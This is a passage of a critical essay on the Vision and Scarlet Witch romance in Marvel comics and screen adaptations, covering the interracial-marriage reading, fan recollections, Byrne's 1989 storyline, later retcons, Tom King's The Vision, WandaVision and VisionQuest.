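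Teutsch is especially good on one panel of #110, which shows Iron Man, Thor and the Black Panther overhearing Quicksilver as he shouts. Quicksilver's words appear above their heads, but neither he nor Wanda is in the panel. Teutsch takes this as a way of asking readers what they would do if they were there. A page or so later the Vision flies over the city, above "the people who will soon judge him", and a caption raises the question of whether he hopes for their tolerance, fears their anger or resents needing either.

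The story doesn't show the thoughts of the Black Panther, the only Black character in the scene. It gives Thor's and Iron Man's thoughts and shows Captain America talking to Wanda, but the Panther flies off alone in his own craft. Teutsch asks whether Englehart left out the Panther's thoughts to placate white readers, but isn't sure. It could also have been caution or a shortage of panels. Whatever the reason, readers of a story about prejudice against a couple don't learn what the Panther thought, though he might have known more about prejudice than the others.

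The Living Bombs pose a different difficulty because they include Black men and women, and Stewart thinks two of the others are Latino and Asian. He understands the intention but suspects that modern readers will find such a diverse group of right-wing extremists implausible. His commenters defend it. One says that people who have fought for their own place in society can become just as hateful when they feel that place is under threat. Another points to groups of the period such as the Weather Underground and the Symbionese Liberation Army, although these were on the far left. Both defences make the bombers more believable, but they also move the story away from race. Anyone may hate an android, whereas the laws that *Loving* struck down came from a particular history in which white people held the power. The white supremacists in #113 are the neo-Nazis, who have no connection with the Living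 Bombs and no interest in the Vision's relationship.

The comparison with interracial marriage is weakest when it comes to the Vision himself. Opponents of interracial marriage had to invent a difference that could justify keeping the partners apart, but Quicksilver can point to real differences. The Vision was made in a laboratory and can't father children in the ordinary way, whereas segregationists often feared the children that mixed couples would have. A defender of a real interracial couple can say that the partners don't differ in kind, but Wanda has to argue that she and the Vision do and that it doesn't matter, which is harder to show. Taken too far, the parable would also suggest that marrying someone of another race is like marrying a machine, which nobody who likes the reading means. Peppard thinks readers of the time probably did see an interracial parable, but adds that the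 Vision is only symbolically racialised.

Thor and Jane Foster make a closer parallel, since a god and a mortal do differ in kind. So the racial reading works best for what happens around the couple: the phone call, the letter, and the reporters at the gate. Englehart drew on his knowledge of how families and strangers behave when they dislike a match.

### What readers thought

The letters pages would be the best source for how readers reacted to all this in the 1970s. Letters about the romance may well have run in #114-121, where reactions to the Living Bombs should have appeared, and letters about the marriage in #138-145, after the wedding, but no text of any has been found. The *FOOM* question is the only response found that certainly dates from the decade, and it suggests that fans were thinking about children.

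Readers' later accounts are recollections, nearly all from the comments on Stewart's blog. In 2022 a commenter called frednotfaith2 thought he remembered a letter, perhaps in #104, speculating that the Avengers might split into factions over the romance. Stu Fischer, writing in 2025 under *Giant-Size Avengers #4 (Jun., 1975)*, says he is ashamed to admit that at twelve, in 1973, he found it ridiculous for Wanda to love a "machine", and that he still thought so through the wedding. He is certain that at least one printed letter compared loving the Vision to loving a toaster, but he hadn't checked his old issues. The racial parallel didn't occur to him then because he thought the Vision was a machine, although he fully understood that the prejudice against mutants stood for racism.

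Fischer remembers that the Vision's being an android kept him from reading the story as a parable, though he was the kind of reader it was meant for and knew how to read superhero comics that way. Ben Herman, commenting in 2023, says that quite a few readers did see an interracial marriage, and that this is why they cared so much about the couple's later attempt at a life in the suburbs. But he only began following comics regularly in the late 1980s, so he is passing on what others have said.

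Some readers remember #113 warmly. Frednotfaith2 bought it new when he was ten and was struck by the scene in which Captain America spoke up for a God of love over a God of hate. He has never been very religious, but the scene means more to him now that his father and both his brothers have married women of other races. Stewart, who was a fifteen-year-old Southern Baptist in 1973, admired the same scene for its idea of faith and still likes it, though he has since lost his own faith.

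A commenter called brucesfl remembers readers writing letters about the wedding issue to ask when Immortus had found time to swap Mantis for the Space Phantom.

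## What later stories did with the marriage

For fourteen years after the wedding, Marvel's writers assumed that the Vision and Wanda had a real marriage. In 1989 the writer and artist John Byrne broke up the marriage, and most stories about the couple since then have either tried to repair the damage or been about the loss.

### The house in New Jersey

The couple left the Avengers in 1981 to try an ordinary life in Leonia, New Jersey. That decision led to two series called *The Vision and the Scarlet Witch*, as DeCandido recounts in *How WandaVision Is Mining Three Separate Histories* (2021). Bill Mantlo and Rick Leonardi made the first, which ran for four issues in 1982. Englehart and the artist Richard Howell made the second, which ran for twelve issues in 1985-86. Marvel's official timeline, *LOVE STORY OF SCARLET WITCH AND VISION*, lists the couple's troubles in the 1982 series as nosy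 neighbours, trick-or-treaters and supervillain siblings.

Bigots then burned down the couple's house. Marvel describes them as an "anti-superhuman group", while DeCandido describes them as anti-mutant rioters. If DeCandido is right, the mob was targeting Wanda for being a mutant, and its motive would differ from that of the Living Bombs, who had thought the Vision unworthy of a human wife.

The couple bought another house, and Englehart's series follows them through a year there. Wanda becomes pregnant in #3, and the remaining nine issues cover the pregnancy in real time, which Englehart says no comic had done before. He tied each story to an event in that month, such as Thanksgiving, Christmas or the tax deadline. Peppard enjoys the Thanksgiving guest list, which includes heroes, villains, mutants, witches and robots.

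The conception scene is Peppard's favourite moment in the relationship. An outpouring of mystical energy threatens to destroy the world, and Wanda absorbs and redirects it. The Vision catches her and makes himself heavier to hold her steady. Wanda then uses the energy to make herself pregnant with twins. Peppard admits that one could call this a prudish virgin pregnancy, but she also sees a husband and wife whose bond is strong enough to save lives and create new ones. She likes the idea that Wanda fathers her own children.

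The twins, Tommy and Billy, are born in #12 (September 1986), while the Grim Reaper, by now a zombie, attacks the Vision. The Vision is their father as an adoptive father would be, because he wanted them and was raising them. The year of dinners and tax returns is better evidence for the marriage than the magic is, because it shows two people choosing each other when nothing forces them to. The magic also left the family vulnerable, because if the boys came only from Wanda's power, a later writer could decide that they were just part of it.

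### Byrne takes the Vision apart

Byrne took over *West Coast Avengers*, the comic about the team's California branch, with #42 (March 1989). He began by returning to a story from some years earlier, in which the Vision had tried to force peace on the world by taking over its computers. The Vision might still know every government's secrets. Peron explains in *West Coast Avengers (vol. 2) #43* how an organisation called Vigilance tricks Mockingbird, a former teammate, into helping to kidnap the Vision. When the Avengers reach him, his organs are floating in tanks and his skeleton is spread over a table. Hank Pym had once pointed to those organs to show how the Vision resembled a man, but Byrne drew them as spare parts.

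The Avengers put the Vision back together in #45. He has a chalk-white body and his old memories, but he feels nothing for his wife or children. To restore his feelings, they need a new recording of Simon Williams's brain patterns, but Simon, who has come back from the dead, refuses. In #47 (summarised in Peron's *Avengers West Coast #47*), Wanda begs the Black Panther for help, and he tells her that the Vision doesn't seem much different from when they last met. Simon confesses to the Wasp that he refused because he is in love with Wanda.

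The Vision's love for Wanda can't have been copied from Simon, because the Avengers recorded Simon's brain patterns in 1964, before she joined the team. The Vision came to love her over years of living and working beside her. Simon, who has the same patterns, also loves her, and the Vision stops loving her when he loses them. This is awkward for anyone who believes that the Vision's love was his own, but he needed the patterns to love her just as other husbands need a brain.

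Byrne then cut the Vision's tie to the original Human Torch. Stewart pieces the new version together from several issues. The Torch had lain in a grave since his last battle, so Ultron never had his body. Ultron had used only old moulds that Professor Horton had thrown away. This was supposed to explain why the Vision's insides had looked so old to the Sentinel. Horton turns up alive and explains why his android and the Vision can't be the same. In #50 the Avengers dig up the Torch, revive him and invite him to join.

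The children disappear last. Twice, a governess looks away and turns back to find the twins gone. Issues #51 and #52 explain that the boys exist only while Wanda is thinking of them, and that they are fragments of the soul of Mephisto, Marvel's rough equivalent of Satan. He takes the fragments back, and the boys cease to exist. Agatha Harkness removes Wanda's memory of them to protect her. According to Marvel, the Vision later ends the marriage by telephone.

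Stewart reports that Byrne wrote on his own online forum some years later that the Vision is a toaster and the Torch isn't. Stewart objects that this contradicts Roy Thomas's conception of the character, and cites Pym's verdict in *Avengers* #58. He also thinks it disrespectful to the writers, including Englehart, who had developed the Vision over twenty years. When Unearthly Visions asked Englehart about the changes, he said, "I hated them." He had felt in tune with the couple and did not like seeing them hurt.

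Being faithful to Thomas can't settle the matter, because a later writer may have a better idea. Peppard's objection goes further. A couple can break up in a comic without anyone rewriting their past, but Byrne's story made the children illusory and evil, and it introduced the rebuilt Vision naked and without a penis. To her, the combination implies that he had never been a real man, and so could never have been a real husband or father. One of her readers, Ben, asks why everyone in the story accepts the Torch as a person. The only difference he can find between the Torch and the Vision is that Horton built the Torch to look like a blond, blue-eyed white man, while the Vision is red and bald. Ben is careful about accusing Byrne of anything, and notes that Byrne quit after a dispute with his editors, before the storyline was finished.

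The toaster view also fits badly with Byrne's own plot. If the Vision had always been an appliance, nothing would have been missing when the Avengers rebuilt him in #45. Wanda grieves because he no longer loves her, and Simon holds back for years because he takes the marriage seriously. Byrne had to remove the Vision's feelings to end the marriage, so the plot depends on his having had them. The attack on the children is more consistent, since Englehart had already made them out of magic.

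### Immortus and the second Torch

Ten years later Kurt Busiek and Roger Stern reversed half of this in *Avengers Forever*, a twelve-part series drawn by Carlos Pacheco and Jesús Merino. In #8 they established that both stories about the Torch were true. Immortus, the time-traveller who conducted the wedding, had duplicated the Torch's body. One body was buried, and Byrne's Avengers later revived it. Ultron rebuilt the other as the Vision. Horton died in 1968, as Englehart had said. The Horton who appeared in 1989 was a shape-changing Space Phantom working for Immortus. Stewart is delighted with this "retcon of a retcon", which gave the Vision his history back and left the Torch available for new stories.

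The Torch's revival makes it harder to defend the Vision's 1975 boast that he had once been a great hero. Nobody else was making that claim then, but the Torch now makes it and has the memories to go with it. The Vision is better off calling himself the Torch's brother, since brothers can share a heritage.

Immortus is a bigger problem for the marriage. Peron describes Immortus's deceptions as part of a long scheme to control the Avengers' future. Immortus arranged for the Vision to discover his origin, performed the couple's wedding, and later arranged the lie about that origin. If he wanted the match for his own purposes, perhaps the couple only did what he had arranged.

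A schemer can bring two people together without altering their feelings. Parents may introduce their daughter to a rich neighbour's son because they want the land, but the marriage is still the couple's own if they come to love each other. Immortus commands time, so unlike ordinary matchmakers he can keep adjusting events until the couple fall in love. Even then, he would be looking for circumstances in which Wanda and the Vision had their own reasons to do so. She loved the Vision for his kindness when she thought her brother was dead, and because he really was kind, learning about Immortus gives her no reason to disown that love.

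It would be different if Immortus had altered the couple's minds. Peron notes that Quicksilver finally accepted his sister's marriage in *Avengers* #176 because Moondragon had altered his. Nobody had answered his objection, and his approval wasn't his own. In *Giant-Size* #4, the Vision proposed just after breaking a spell on Wanda, and she accepted with a clear mind. Immortus did choose when the Vision would learn about the Torch, which may have given the Vision the confidence to propose. But what the Vision learned was true, at least after Busiek and Stern's revisions.

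### The Vision builds a wife

Wanda regained her memories of her sons in the 2004 storyline *Avengers Disassembled*. She lost control of her powers, and the Vision crashed one of the team's jets into the Avengers' mansion. He melted, and robots resembling Ultron came out of his mouth. She-Hulk tore him apart in the fight. Ultron had made the Vision to destroy the Avengers, and the Vision had refused, but his former wife had now used him for that purpose. In *House of M* (2005), Wanda remade the world so that mutants were in the majority, then turned nine-tenths of them into ordinary humans. Peppard tries to read all this as revenge for what Marvel did to Wanda's family, but she can't quite do so because the scene she loves best now leads to madness, murder and something close to genocide.

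Tony Stark later rebuilt the Vision. In *The Vision*, a twelve-issue series by Tom King and Gabriel Hernández Walta that began in November 2015, the Vision tries family life again, this time with androids. He builds a wife, Virginia, and they make teenage twins, Viv and Vin. The family moves to a suburb of Washington, where the neighbours find them fascinating and frightening. The series won an Eisner Award, the American comics industry's main prize.

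Issue #7, with art by Michael Walsh, retells the Vision's life with Wanda in short scenes, which the fan encyclopedia Marvel Fandom describes. In the first, he tells her a joke in bed. One toaster asks another whether it ever feels empty, and the other is astonished to meet a talking toaster. Wanda laughs until he laughs too. In a later scene, she is fussing over the twins' blanket, and he tells her gently that the boys aren't real. She calls him a toaster and says he is the one who isn't real.

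King changes the order of events. In Byrne's story, the Vision has already lost his feelings when the truth about the twins comes out. Here he knows it while he still loves Wanda, and has been going along with the pretence. Gizmodo's *The Vision and the Scarlet Witch Had Marvel Comics’ Most Fucked-Up Superhero Romance* observes that this turns the cheerful 1985 series into a cover for psychological trauma. King also makes clever use of Byrne's word "toaster". Wanda, who knows better than anyone that the Vision can be hurt, chooses it as the cruellest thing she can say, and the fact that it hurts him shows that it is wrong as a description of what he is.

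The last flashback takes place after the marriage has ended. The Vision, his feelings restored, sees Wanda happy with Simon and turns to leave. She follows him and gives him a gem containing a copy of her brainwaves, hoping he can use it to find someone suited to him. The issue then returns to the present, where he is in bed with Virginia, whose mind he made from that copy. He tells her the joke about the toasters, and she doesn't laugh.

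Wanda gave her brain patterns freely, whereas Ultron never had Simon's consent to use his. But Wanda agreed only to let the Vision copy her mind. She can't commit Virginia, the woman made from that copy, to marrying him, just as a mother can't consent to marriage for her daughter. Peppard doubts that Virginia could have consented to the marriage when she was created, and finds her early subservience disturbing. The Vision that Peppard fell in love with wanted a partner who he openly admitted was more powerful than he was.

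The Vision's own history suggests that Virginia could consent to the marriage afterwards, because he also woke up with a purpose someone else had chosen, and he rejected it. But Ultron's enemies were ready to take him in. Virginia lives with the husband who made her and the other people he made, among neighbours who are afraid of her. Her position is closer to that of Mantis, whom the priests raised from childhood to marry a tree. For her consent to mean much, Virginia would need to know that she could leave and have somewhere to go.

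Gizmodo attributes the Vision's wish for a family to loneliness after Wanda, and the series does not treat it as a malfunction. A review on the anthropology blog Savage Minds goes further, saying that love, marriage and parenthood had legitimated his claim to humanity. If the Vision sees it that way too, he has misunderstood what the marriage showed. Wanda's "yes" supported his claim because she might have said no, and a wife built to order can't give him the same assurance. The reviewer thinks the new family are most human when they fail to be perfect, as in their quarrels at dinner and trouble at school. Those failures support Virginia's and the twins' claim to humanity more than they support his.

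### WandaVision, the reprints and VisionQuest

The television series *WandaVision* (2021) used nearly everything in this history except the wedding at the temple. The Vision had died in the film *Avengers: Infinity War* (2018), and in her grief Wanda creates a false suburban life in the style of old American sitcoms, with a living husband. The New Jersey suburb and the twins' names come from the 1980s comics. DeCandido, writing after four episodes, compared Wanda's control over the town with *House of M*. Byrne's white, unfeeling Vision appears later and debates with Wanda's Vision which of them is the real one.

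Marvel had meanwhile changed how it sold *Giant-Size Avengers* #4. It first collected the story as Mantis's and now sells it mainly as that of the Vision and the Scarlet Witch, who share a few wedding panels with her. The reprint list at ComicBooks.com includes Italian, French and Brazilian editions between 1976 and 1985, but the first American collection of the saga, *Celestial Madonna*, came out only in 2002. In 2005 the issue appeared in a book named after the Vision and the Scarlet Witch, and two more collections with the couple's names in their titles followed in 2020, just before *WandaVision*. The issue is also in several series that reprint *Avengers* in order, including a 2023 omnibus. The themed books are better evidence of its standing, because those series would have included it anyway.

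*VisionQuest*, whose eight episodes ran on Disney+ from 13 October to 10 November 2026, takes its name from Byrne's storyline and starts with the white Vision in the same condition, with his memories restored but no emotional attachment to them. He refuses to look at the memories that belonged to the husband Wanda created, because he thinks that husband was unreal. This condition ended the marriage in the comics, but in the series he gradually overcomes it, and in the seventh episode he accepts the memories as his own and Tommy as his son.

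The villain is Virgil Horton, a grandson of Phineas Horton. Virgil has put his dead wife's mind into an android called Jocasta, and he plans to take over the Vision's body so he can live with her again. When Jocasta finds out, she attacks him, and he destroys her. Jocasta clearly resembles Virginia, except that she has the chance to refuse Virgil's plan.

Wanda is absent for almost the whole series. Kevin Feige, the president of Marvel Studios, thought the show should "stand on its own", according to GamesRadar+'s *Kevin Feige didn't want Wanda Maximoff to reunite with Vision in VisionQuest*. The finale therefore reunites the Vision with his sons. Tommy and his brother Billy save the Vision's life together, and Tommy then asks whether Wanda might be alive (Diaz, 2026, *Do Tommy and Billy Reunite in the VISIONQUEST Finale?*). The Vision answers that he believes they will all say hello again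 someday. *VisionQuest Ending Explained* (Cainan, 2026) calls the ending hopeful, although the Vision doesn't get back his old life with her.

The Scarlet Witch returns in the last second of the *VisionQuest* finale, after the credits have begun, as Luther (2026) reports in *VisionQuest's Finale Brings Back More Than One Familiar MCU Face*. Doctor Doom wakes her because he wants her power. Her husband and sons, who are making plans to meet in New Jersey, don't know she is alive.
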